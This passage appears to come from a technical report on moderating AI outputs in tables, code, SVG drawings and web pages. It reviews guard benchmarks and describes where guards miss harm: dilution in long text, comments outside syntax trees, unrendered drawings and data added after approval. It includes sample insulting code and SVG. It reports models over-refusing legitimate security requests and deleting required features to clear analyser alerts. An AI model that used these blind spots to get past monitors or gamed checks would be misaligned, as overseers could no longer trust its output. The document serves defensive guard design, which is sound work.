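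In a further experiment by Ma and colleagues, doubling the number of columns in a row-by-row table multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by 0.80. Extra columns therefore reduced accuracy more than extra rows, which is a reason to doubt that repeated headers are enough for wide tables, because the guard still has to count across to the right column. A label beside each value removes the need to count. But the tables in the main comparison had at most 256 cells, compared with the register's 4,800, and a single header might become a much bigger problem over 400 rows.

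Models also had trouble with columns in other tests. *ViTaB-A* (2026) asked models to cite the cells behind an answer, and they named the correct row 1.3 to 2 times as often as the correct column in Markdown and image tables. When *MMTU* (2025) planted a fact in a cell of a large real table, accuracy quickly fell below 50% once the table had more than 25 columns. By contrast, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that a model could find and copy one column among up to 60 in CSV text almost without error. However, that model also had training rows in which the column matched the answer, which may have made the column easier to find, and a guard has no such examples.

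A guard also isn't told what specific content to look for. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *NeedleInATable* that GPT-4o correctly answered 68% of questions that contained a keyword from the table, such as a date, but only 26% of those that asked for a cell by its row and column number. It did worst in the middle rows of large tables. A guard instructed to find anything harmful has no keyword to lead it to Daniel's row.

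Today's strongest models are probably much better at these tasks than the models tested. But many guards have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, so results for small models may still roughly apply to them.

### Harmful text in long documents

There appears to be no published test of guard models on harmful tables or workbooks. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, for example, compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples, but none of its four source datasets is a collection of tables. A direct test would be easy to design. It could put the same mild insult in a sentence, in a short table and in row 400 of a long table, with and without repeated headers. It could also include many harmless tables to measure false alarms. For now, the closest evidence comes from long prose.

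Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took short labelled samples of user prompts and model responses from 17 existing safety benchmarks and surrounded each one with harmless passages from Wikipedia. The resulting texts ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, with the sample at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. The published comparison has 15 entries for 13 guards because two guards appear in both a strict and a loose mode.

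With those two guards in strict mode, average recall across the 13 fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
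| GuardReasoner | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

Most of these guards flagged a smaller share of both harmful and harmless samples as the text grew. WildGuard was an exception. At the greatest length, 39.7% of its outputs were too garbled to yield a verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error. That explains much of its 43% false-positive rate. A live service could catch such failures by running another check whenever a verdict is unreadable. The performance of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell much less, and part of that fall also came from garbled output, which it produced 6.5% of the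 time.

In a longer text, the guard has more to read and the harmful part makes up a smaller share. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful sample until it filled the whole text. Average recall then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points when Wikipedia text filled the space. They conclude that most of the loss comes from dilution rather than length itself. This separation is only approximate, because repetition also puts copies of the harmful text at the start and end, where guards detect it best. Length may therefore lower recall by more than 18 points when the harmful text occurs once, in the middle.

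Another experiment supports the idea that dilution lowers recall. Chen and colleagues limited six guards' attention to the harmful sample and the guards' own instructions, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the harmful sample, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the texts, so some of the apparent recall on long texts may be luck.

The same six guards lost recall with other kinds of filler: 41 points in chat conversations, 35 in program code and 33 in Chinese text. Code is the closest of these to structured output, and recall in code was still 49% at the greatest length. Tables would probably dilute harmful text too, but these figures don't show by how much. The harmful responses in the source benchmarks are typically 60 to 270 words long, whereas the insult to Daniel is a single word.

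### Checking a long text in pieces

Since dilution is the main problem, Chen and colleagues split long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and had the guard classify each one. If the guard flags any piece, the whole text counts as harmful. The full method classifies the complete text first and accepts an "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise, it chooses a piece size based on the text's length and whether the text is a prompt or a response.

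Averaged over six guards and all lengths, this raised the F1 score from 64.9 to 82.0, which implies that recall rose from a little over half to about 84%. At 32,768 words, F1 rose from 40.2 to 79.4, close to its value on short texts. The three guards with the lowest initial F1 scores gained 27 to 31 points, while PolyGuard, which had the highest, gained only 2. At the greatest length, the guard had to process nearly three times as many tokens.

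The false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. More than half the samples in this benchmark are harmful, so the F1 score barely reflects the extra false alarms. In a service where 9,900 of 10,000 replies are harmless, the same increase would wrongly flag about 1,200 more replies. In the longest texts, shrinking the pieces from 512 words to 64 raised the false-positive rate from 35% to 75%. The rate might be higher still for ordinary documents, because Chen and colleagues had removed any filler passage that a set of guards flagged.

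They also tested a method that takes less compute, which strengthens the parts of the guard that attend most to harmful text. It raised F1 to 76.4 with a false-positive rate of 21.9%, but it requires access to the guard's internals, so a service that rents its guard from another company can't use it.

Each piece of a table should contain whole rows and repeat the header, although nobody seems to have tested that combination. If the guard wrongly flags a fraction $p$ of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a harmless table of $n$ pieces with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The 400-row register has 50 pieces of eight rows, so with an error rate of 1% per piece, the guard would flag a harmless register 39% of the time. With a rate of 0.1%, it would do so 5% of the time. Using twenty rows per piece would reduce the number of pieces to 20 and the 39% to 18%, but each offending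 cell would have more harmless text around it, so the guard would be more likely to miss it.

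## Harmful wording and harmful function in code

A text guard can read a program much as it reads a table, but a program also does something when it runs. A check on code therefore has to answer two questions: does the program contain harmful words, and does it do harm? Suppose the teacher of class 7B asks for a small program to update the register, and the model writes this:

```python
# Daniel is a dimwit, so nobody will notice
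def update_totals(register):
    for pupil in register:
        if pupil.name == "Daniel Roe":
            pupil.absent += 1
    print("Totals updated")
```

The loop falsifies Daniel's record by adding a day to his absences, as the macro did in the earlier workbook. It would still do so if the insulting comment, the program's only offensive wording, were deleted, whereas deleting the loop would leave a program that is rude but harmless.

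### Getting the words out of a program

To check the wording, software can first split the program into tokens, here meaning units of code such as names, symbols, strings and comments. A parser then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which records how they fit together. In this program, the tree has an addition inside a condition, inside a loop, inside a function. Python's standard parser leaves comments out of the tree because they have no effect when a program runs, so an extractor that used only the tree would miss the insult. The extractor can take names and strings from the tree, but it has to take comments from the list of tokens.

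| Element | Extracted text |
|---|---|
| Comment | Daniel is a dimwit, so nobody will notice |
| Names | update_totals, register, pupil, name, absent |
| String literals (text in quotation marks) | Daniel Roe; Totals updated |

The text guard then receives a few short phrases instead of a program. The extractor can also split names into words, so that `worstPupilEver` becomes "worst pupil ever". Extraction should reduce the dilution that lowered recall in the *LongGuard* tests. It also helps the service work out who might see the insult, since usually only programmers read comments, while a string may appear on a pupil's screen.

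But extraction can separate words that belong together. If a program stores `{"Good at": "Nothing"}` for Daniel, the extractor has to keep the two strings together, just as a table has to keep its header. Extraction also misses text that the program reads from a file or assembles while running. It can also lose the reason for using a word. A program that removes insults from pupils' messages may contain a long list of insults, and the extracted list will look like abuse. Giving the guard the surrounding lines as well would help, though it would somewhat dilute the extracted text.

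### Bedrock's filters for code

AWS sells a check on wording in code as part of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025), an announcement of 19 November, extends the service's filters to harmful content in comments, variable and function names, and string literals. The documentation page, AWS's *Code domain support*, adds descriptions that accompany the code, along with "programming logic and implementation details". It distinguishes three types of content:

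- text with coding intent, such as a request for a function or an explanation of one
- code on its own
- hybrid content, which mixes the two

The page doesn't explain whether the service parses the code or simply gives all the text to a model.

Customers use the same filters for code as for prose. The content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. Customers can also ban topics they choose or detect personal information. In one of AWS's examples, the service finds the name "Jeff" in a comment. For code, the content filters and banned topics require the service's Standard tier.

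AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a page that summarises the launch post, puts the number of programming languages at twelve. A third-party digest, AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails expands support for code domain* (2025), names four of them: Python, JavaScript, Java and C++. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only human languages. Human languages matter for code too, because people write comments and strings in them. AWS warns that its guardrails are ineffective in languages they don't support.

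Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives accuracy figures, so a customer who wants to know the recall or false-positive rate on code has to measure it.

The size of each piece also affects the check. By default, Bedrock checks a streamed reply every 50 characters, or about one line of code, so a 5,000-character function would need 100 checks. HKU SPACE's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows*, a repost of an AWS article, recommends checking every 1,000 characters, or waiting until the coding assistant saves or commits a file. However, the article's sample program cuts saved files at exactly every 1,000th character, which can split a comment or a function in two. Cutting between functions would avoid this.

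### False alarms on technical words

AWS's documentation gives an example of a prompt that its content filter classes as sexual. The prompt asks for the rest of a Python function called `extract_movies`, described as "extract all movies with nudity content". AWS presents this as a correct detection, but the finished function would only return a list of films. A parent could use it to hide those films from a child, and someone else could use the same code to find them, so reading more of the code wouldn't show what the user wants. A service for young children might still block the request, but on most other services the block would look like a false alarm.

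Ordinary technical terms can cause the same problem. One developer complained online that Microsoft's Azure filter had blocked descriptions of software tools containing "click element" or "fill form field". Another complained that it had stopped a model during a source code review. These complaints can't show how often such errors occur.

Guards sometimes flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a process. On XSTest, a collection of such prompts, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% for its own guard, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for another. These rates are for prompts on many subjects, so they may not apply to programs.

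Security work routinely involves alarming words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of those containing terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. These refusals came from the chat models themselves, but a separate guard trained on similar examples could plausibly make the same mistake.

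However, teaching a model to ignore alarming words would leave most of these refusals in place. If those two groups make up the whole dataset, the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and those requests would account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals.

Skill files, which give coding agents instructions for a task, offer evidence closer to code. *SkillGate* (2026) tested detectors on 1,500 harmless skill files. Its own detector wrongly flagged 17 on average, or 1.13%. Two scanners that matched security vocabulary flagged far more, often at a severity that would interrupt the developer. A third scanner, which also used a language model, flagged only 11, mostly because it rarely flagged anything. SkillGate caught more than four times as many malicious files as the third scanner did.

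### Rules over the syntax tree

The second question, whether a program does harm, requires a different kind of check. Static analysis examines a program without running it, typically by applying rules to the syntax tree. A rule describes a pattern in the tree, such as a call to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. The analyser searches for that pattern and reports each line where it appears. Because the rule matches only actual calls, the word "eval" in a comment doesn't trigger it, though it would trigger a simple word list.

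Three common analysers work differently. Bandit builds a Python program's syntax tree and runs security checks on the tree. Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. CodeQL stores the program in a database and can follow data across functions, for example from a text box to a database command that uses what the user typed.

A match shows that a program contains a certain structure, but the same structure may be harmful in one program and necessary in another. A program that matches no rule may still be harmful. The syntax tree of `update_totals` contains a loop, a comparison and an addition, as do the trees of many legitimate programs. A rule against adding one to a pupil's absences would also flag a program that records real absences.

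Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how well such rules work on model-written code. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on Python programs from three test sets and judged each program's security by a separate method. The table converts their percentages for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, into numbers of programs. The model answered each task three times, and the table includes only the programs that worked.

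| Test set | How they judged security | Insecure programs flagged (recall) | Secure programs flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 9 of 215 (4%) | 3 of 132 (2%) |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running program | 22 of 68 (32%) | 35 of 98 (36%) |
| RiskyPy | A language model's verdict | 90 of 96 (94%) | 99 of 115 (86%) |

The analysers flagged 94% of the insecure programs in that test set, but they also flagged 86% of the secure ones. On BaxBench, they flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. A flag was therefore weak evidence in both sets that a program was insecure. On SecEvalPlus, they flagged insecure programs nearly twice as often as secure ones, but flagged only 12 of the 347 programs.

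Differences between the test sets explain much of the variation in recall. RiskyPy kept only tasks whose solutions had triggered one of the two analysers, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus do not follow a recognisable pattern in the code. In BaxBench, the tasks require a server that accepts connections from outside its own container, and the most frequent alert comes from a Semgrep rule against that setting. The rule may be sensible in general, but here it flags something the user asked for.

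A service could send each alert back to the model and ask for a repair. When Lunghi and colleagues tried this on BaxBench, the models removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction to put the task first. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, repairs guided by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs with no alerts, but the separate security verdicts showed a significant improvement in only two. The disappearance of an alert therefore doesn't prove that the repaired program is safer.

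### CodeShield, insecure code and malicious code

Meta's LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guards for AI agents, includes a static analyser called CodeShield. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that CodeShield checks code in seven programming languages for more than 50 types of security weakness. It is fast enough to run while a user waits. A first layer takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of cases, and a more thorough second layer handles the rest in about 300 milliseconds on average.

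Chennabasappa and colleagues report that CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, meaning that 4 of every 100 flags were false alarms and it missed 21 of every 100 insecure pieces of code. The figures predate LlamaFirewall, as *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) had already published them for the detector inside CodeShield, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeated them. They are based on 50 hand-labelled pieces of model-written code per language, so they describe a fairly small sample of code from 2023 models.

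Precision also depends on how common insecure code is. If half of the labelled pieces were insecure, precision of 96% and recall of 79% would imply a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. In a service where only 5% of programs are insecure, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag about 40 insecure and 31 secure programs out of every 1,000, so its precision would be 56%.

These figures measure the detection of insecure code, which has a weakness that somebody else could exploit. Malicious code does harm by design. A login page that lets an intruder read the database is insecure, but its author may have meant no harm. The program that changes Daniel's absences may have no security weakness. LlamaFirewall lists CodeShield among its defences against malicious code that an attacker tricks an agent into writing, but leaves broader coverage of malicious code execution to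 future work.

CodeShield's detection and false-alarm rates were different in a test on malicious code. *STELP* (2026) reports that on InjectedHumanEval, a set of programs that includes malicious samples, CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious programs and wrongly blocked 7% of the harmless ones. These results come from the developers of a rival system, so they need independent confirmation.

Rule-based scanners have also performed poorly on malicious packages in PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a scanner called Bandit4Mal classified only a third of packages correctly, with 1,927 false alarms and 1,080 misses. Another scanner, GuardDog, detected 68% of newer malicious packages, down from 94% of older ones, which suggests that rules written for known malware may need frequent updates.

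### Having a model read the program

A language model can consider what a program is for. The name `update_totals` suggests the function adds something up, but the code singles out one boy and changes his record. A capable model could notice that mismatch without a special rule. It could also recognise that a message filter's list of insults serves a harmless purpose.

The result is still a judgement, and reasonable reviewers disagree. To check the model used to judge RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label 50 programs as secure or insecure. The engineers agreed on 66% of the programs, while the model's labels matched one engineer's on 74% and the other's on 72%. Where the engineers agreed, the model's label matched theirs 85% of the time. So the model was about as consistent as a third engineer would have been, but its labels can't settle the cases where engineers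 disagree. The test covered security weaknesses, and a model may be better or worse at recognising malice.

A model may also give too much weight to names and comments. One test is to give everything in a program a neutral name and remove the comments, which doesn't change what the program does. A verdict on function should stay the same after that edit, though a verdict on wording may change. The opposite test keeps the wording and changes one line, so that the program adds a day to the absences of every pupil who was away. The machine-learning detectors in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* lost 20–30% of their accuracy when changes to the form of the code altered the features they relied on.

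*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) studied errors by detectors of malicious skills. To avoid false alarms, it recommends asking whether a suspicious operation supports the skill's stated purpose, and treating anything the detector couldn't inspect as uncertain rather than malicious. It also divides misses into those where the detector never identified the malicious part and those where its findings didn't lead to a block. A better model would help with the first group, but the second requires changing how the system turns findings into a verdict.

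Some harm lies outside the code that a detector analyses. PyGuard, the detector from *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, analyses the behaviour of Python files and had only 2 false alarms and 19 misses on its evaluation set. In 8 of the misses, the package contained no malicious code but imported another package that did. Another 6 packages installed code from elsewhere while running, and 5 had their malicious part in files that weren't Python. Better analysis of the packages' Python code wouldn't have caught any of these. Similarly, nobody can tell from an address in generated code alone whether the site is a scam.

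### Running the program

A service can run `update_totals` in a sandbox on a copy of the register and compare the copy before and after. In this example, Daniel's absences go from 3 to 4. The service can also record which files the program opened and which outside addresses it tried to contact. This works whatever names the program uses and however it builds its text. The guard can also check any messages the program prints.

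The comparison shows that the program changed a number, but not whether the new number is wrong. To determine that, the service needs information about what should have happened, perhaps from the teacher's request or a separate record of absences. A sandbox also shows only what happened in one run. If the program acts only on the last day of term, or only when the register has more than 100 rows, a short test may miss it. Running the program with several dates and registers would catch more cases, but it can't cover every possible input. Programs that wait for a click, a password or a reply from a website may not get far enough to do anything.

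A program that crashes can also look safe. On BaxBench, one way of feeding analyser alerts back to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reduced the share of programs that attacks could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, because many servers no longer accepted the connections the attacks needed. A sandbox therefore has to confirm that a program worked before a lack of harmful effects counts as evidence that the program is safe.

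*STELP* is stricter and controls what a program is allowed to do. The operator lists the permitted functions, packages and language features, and can limit running time and the depth of loops. On InjectedHumanEval, it blocked every malicious program and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. The original HumanEval consists of short programming exercises, so most of the harmless programs probably needed few special functions. Real office programs need permission to read files and contact other services, and each extra permission lets a harmful program do more. Permissions also wouldn't protect Daniel, because a program that updates the register needs permission to change absences, and `update_totals` does nothing else.

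### Working programs and security knowledge

Tests of code moderation often mix two kinds of harmful request, those for a working malicious program and those for an explanation of how such programs work. A person can run the program immediately but would still have to act on the explanation. Security teachers and defenders also need explanations, so a service may want a much stricter policy for programs.

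Mixing harmful explanations and malicious programs in one test set makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful explanations but only 50% of malicious programs. On a test set with 80 explanations and 20 programs, its recall would be 82%. On a set with the proportions reversed, its recall would be 58%. Without separate labels, a tester couldn't tell whether the guard had got worse or the mix had changed.

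In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) sorted 3,133 prompts from four existing benchmarks into requests for code and requests for knowledge. Five language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, labelled each prompt, and a majority vote decided its category. After a final quality check, the released collection contained 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge.

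Wording is a poor way to separate requests for code from requests for knowledge. Young and Moody filtered CySecBench, one of the four benchmarks and a large collection of security prompts, for phrases typical of requests for code, such as "write", "generate" or "create a script". The models classed 1,125 of the 1,820 prompts that passed the filter, or 62%, as requests for knowledge. For example, a request to "develop a plan" asks for text, even though "develop" often refers to software.

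The five models agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.876 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On CySecBench, where the two kinds of request were hardest to separate, kappa was 0.775. But no person checked a sample of the labels, so the study measures how consistent the models were rather than how accurate, and models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

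The two released groups also differ in subject. All 388 knowledge prompts come from a general collection of harmful requests, such as requests for advice on insider trading. Young and Moody did not release the 1,125 knowledge prompts from CySecBench. If a guard did worse on the 1,554 code prompts than on the knowledge prompts, the reason could be the subject rather than the code. It would be fairer to compare the knowledge prompts with the 129 code prompts from the same collection.

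The labels describe requests, so they are only a starting point for moderating output. A model asked for a malicious program may refuse, explain the idea, write code that doesn't run, or write code that works. A tester would have to collect and label the replies, and often the only way to tell whether a program works is to run it in a sandbox. The collection also contains no harmless requests, so measuring false alarms would require a matching set of ordinary programs and legitimate security lessons.

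## Charts, drawings and web pages checked after rendering

Markup for a drawing resembles a program, except that running it produces a picture. Suppose the model decorates the class 7B register with this small SVG file:

```xml
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="60" r="25"/>
  <path d="M35 42 L28 8 L46 37 Z"/>
  <path d="M65 42 L72 8 L54 37 Z"/>
</svg>
```

A browser draws a round black head with two long ears beside one pupil's name, Daniel. The drawing would pass for a rabbit if it appeared beside every pupil's name, but beside Daniel's alone it looks more like an insulting picture of a donkey. The source contains no word for a head, an ear or an animal, so a text guard would have to identify the drawing from its coordinates.

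### Source without descriptive words

Each shape in an SVG file has its own coordinates and colours, as *Socratic Chart* (2025) explains. An author can label the shapes, but according to *mEOL* (2026), many files have no labels or have uninformative ones such as "Layer_1" and "path123". Text can also disappear from the source, because design programs can convert letters to curves so that a picture looks the same on a computer without the right font.

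For a plotted chart, the model usually writes a short program, which might contain this line:

```python
plt.bar(register["Pupil"], register["Absent"], color=register["Colour"])
```

The line names three columns but contains no pupils, heights or colours. The bars exist only after the program has run on the register.

Diagrams are often easier to check. In a format such as Graphviz, the model lists boxes and arrows by name and leaves the layout to software, so a text guard can find an arrow from "Daniel Roe" to "Why we lost". A web page's source also contains words, but its styling rules determine where they go and whether they appear, so Daniel's name and the heading "Worst in class" may be side by side on the screen even if they are hundreds of lines apart in the source.

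### Working out the picture from the source

A capable model might work out what a drawing looks like without seeing it rendered. An early test of this, *VGBench* (Zou, Cai and colleagues, 2024), used 4,279 items in several vector formats. The language models of the time did well overall but worse on SVG, which Zou and colleagues class as low-level.

Later tests separate describing a drawing from understanding it. *SVGenius* (2025), for example, has one set of questions about colours, shapes, positions and quantities, and another about what a drawing means or what people would use it for. A guard needs to understand the drawing, because it could correctly count one circle and two triangles in the file above and still not recognise a donkey.

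Training can improve a model's ability to tell what a drawing looks like from its code. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model trained on 359,000 pairs to write SVG from pictures and to produce pictures from SVG. Given only the code, it answered more questions about a drawing's appearance than a model trained in one direction. But *VectorGym* (2026), whose tasks include writing captions for drawings, found significant performance gaps in frontier models.

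So a strong model may recognise a simple icon from its source, but most guards are much smaller and trained mainly on prose. A service doesn't have to rely on this skill, because ordinary software can draw the picture exactly.

### From source to image to verdict

The check then has four steps:

1. A browser or drawing program opens the source on an isolated machine, because drawings and pages can contain scripts.
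2. When the layout has settled, the program saves an image.
3. Software collects the visible text. It copies characters from the page's text elements, and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read any letters that exist only as shapes.
4. A vision-language guard, which is a guard model that accepts images as well as text, receives the image and the text together and returns a verdict.

Some drawing tools already perform the first two steps to improve their output. *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs* (2026) describes a method that renders a model's SVG and shows the model the image so that it can correct its drawing. A service could send the same image to a guard.

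The third step matters because some services score certain harms only in text. OpenAI's service scores harassment this way, so it could catch the word "dimwit" in a picture only after OCR.

Collecting the text separately also helps with long pages. Suppose a page is 12,000 pixels long, and the guard shrinks every image until its longest side is 1,200 pixels. Letters 16 pixels high would then be 1.6 pixels high, too small to read. The service could cut the page into overlapping screen-sized images, but a cut might separate a chart from its caption, much as cutting a table separates values from their header.

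### What one image misses

A single image shows a page on one screen at one moment. Many pages use one column on a phone and two or three on a monitor, so a caption may end up beside a different picture. An animation may begin with an empty frame. Menus, tabs and tooltips appear only when the user interacts with the page.

The service can capture more images of a page, but their number grows quickly. Three screen sizes, four moments and six items to click make 72 combinations. False alarms add up, as they do across the pieces of a long table. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images could flag a harmless page just over half the time, though the real figure would probably be lower because the images would mostly look alike. Skipping near-duplicates would reduce the number of images to check.

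Alternatively, the service could remove animation and hidden panels before delivery, or give the teacher a fixed picture. A fixed picture guarantees that the guard and the teacher see the same thing, but the teacher can't edit or click on it.

Checking more images doesn't help with charts that get their data later. The model might produce an empty chart that takes its labels from a "Nickname" column. If somebody types "Dimwit" in Daniel's row after the guard approves the chart, the insult will appear as his label. To catch this, the service has to check new text when it arrives or check the chart each time the program draws it.

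### Vision-language guards on ordinary images

No published test appears to cover moderation of SVG drawings written by a model, and charts and web pages may be equally untested. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual output, describes SVG benchmarks for generation and understanding but none for moderation. Developers may see little need for one. *VFIG* (2026), which introduces models that turn figures into SVG, marks safeguards as not applicable, partly because the models don't produce natural images or faces. The case for checking after rendering therefore rests on the fact that the picture doesn't exist until software draws it, and on how well guards judge ordinary images.

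*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares text-only guards with guards that accept images. Its tests include 3,295 images without text and 3,282 images paired with a user's text. Na later ran a smaller guard, ResponseGuard, on the same tests in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). The table gives the guards' F1 scores.

| Guard | Images alone | Images with text |
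|---|---|---|
| Text-only guards | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a general-purpose model | 43.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44.4 | 63.0 |
| ResponseGuard 2B | 65.5 | 82.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 70.8 | 85.6 |

The text-only guards score zero because they can't accept images, so their scores don't measure their judgement. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts images but flagged almost nothing in those without text. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to training on pairs of images and text. A developer who sends this guard screenshots alone may therefore get "safe" verdicts that are little evidence of safety.

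Even the best score on images alone is modest. If half the images were harmful, a guard that flagged all of them would have an F1 score of 66.7. GuardReasoner-VL also had an advantage because its developers took its test and training images from the same collections. Those collections include hateful memes, which combine pictures and text as charts and posters do.

To train the guard to find a harmful part in mostly harmless material, Liu and colleagues merged pairs of examples and labelled the result harmful if either half was harmful. A screenshot of a long web page with one unkind drawing is a similar case. Removing the merging step from training lowered the guard's scores.

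### Speed and false alarms on images

GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and Na tested whether a guard needs to do this. ResponseGuard instead turns the request, the reply and the image into one list of numbers, $h$. It compares $h$ with two reference lists for safe content and four for harmful content, all learned in training. The probability of harm is

$$p = \sigma(z_{\text{harm}} - z_{\text{safe}}), \qquad z_c = \log\left(\frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{k=1}^{K_c} e^{\cos(h,\,r_k^c)/\beta}\right)$$

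Here $r_k^c$ is one of the $K_c$ references for class $c$, and the cosine measures its similarity to $h$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.2 gives the closest references the most weight. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds to reach a verdict, plus 88 for an image, while the 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds. Checking the 72 images from the page above one after another would take roughly 11 seconds with ResponseGuard and 12 minutes with GuardReasoner-VL. ResponseGuard was also slightly better at detecting harmful replies, with an average F1 score of 77.3 against 76.6. But those replies are text, and the images come from the user, so the result doesn't measure how well either guard checks images made by a model.

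ResponseGuard made more false alarms on images than on text. On average, 81.7% of its flags were correct on text but only 67.7% on images, while its recall fell less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. Na suspects the cause is the vision encoder, which converts images into numbers, because both guards kept theirs unchanged during training. He didn't test this by training a version with an adjustable encoder. If he is right, charts and diagrams could be even harder for an encoder that learned mostly from photographs.

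The two guards also differ in how a service can adjust them. Nearly all of GuardReasoner-VL's scores (99.8%) were effectively 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust its threshold. When Na limited its false-positive rate to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores are more evenly spread. When it made no decision on the half of the images it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 20.1% to 8.4%.

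A fast guard can also check a reply after each sentence and stop it partway through. ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but also stopped 28.5% of harmless ones. Checking partway through works less well for drawings. The SVG file above starts with a circle, and the drawing doesn't look like a donkey until the ears are added.

### Moderation services on generated pictures

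*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation services on AI-generated pictures. The researchers used a language model to turn news captions into harmful prompts, then gave both the original captions and the harmful prompts to five image models. People labelled 1,500 of the pictures, with at least four votes on each. The table shows each service's recall, then its precision, at a threshold of 0.5.

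| Type of harm | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

A different threshold would fix some of these misses. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a random harmful picture scores higher than a random harmless one. For self-harm, OpenAI's service has an AUC of 0.95, so a lower threshold would catch many more than the 14.9% of harmful pictures it catches now. For hate speech, its AUC is 0.49, no better than chance, so no threshold would help. OpenAI doesn't score hate in images, so the test used the highest score in any other category.

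ShieldGemma had a higher recall on hate speech, at 56%, but the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 38% of the pictures without hate speech. An insulting drawing of Daniel would be closest to the categories in the last two rows of the table, where no service had both high recall and few false alarms. The human labellers also agreed least on those categories.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues looked at harmful pictures that all three services had missed. Some contained words with misspellings, distorted letters or unusual angles, which may have hidden part of the meaning from the services. They didn't measure how often this happened. Text on a rendered chart or page usually comes from a font and has clean edges, so OCR should read it more accurately than lettering generated by an image model. It could still misread sideways axis labels, tiny print and hand-drawn letters.

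### Words and pictures that are harmful only together

Daniel's name and the drawing with long ears are each harmless alone. A service that checks the picture and the OCR text separately would pass both, so the guard should receive them together, though this helps only if the guard can combine them.

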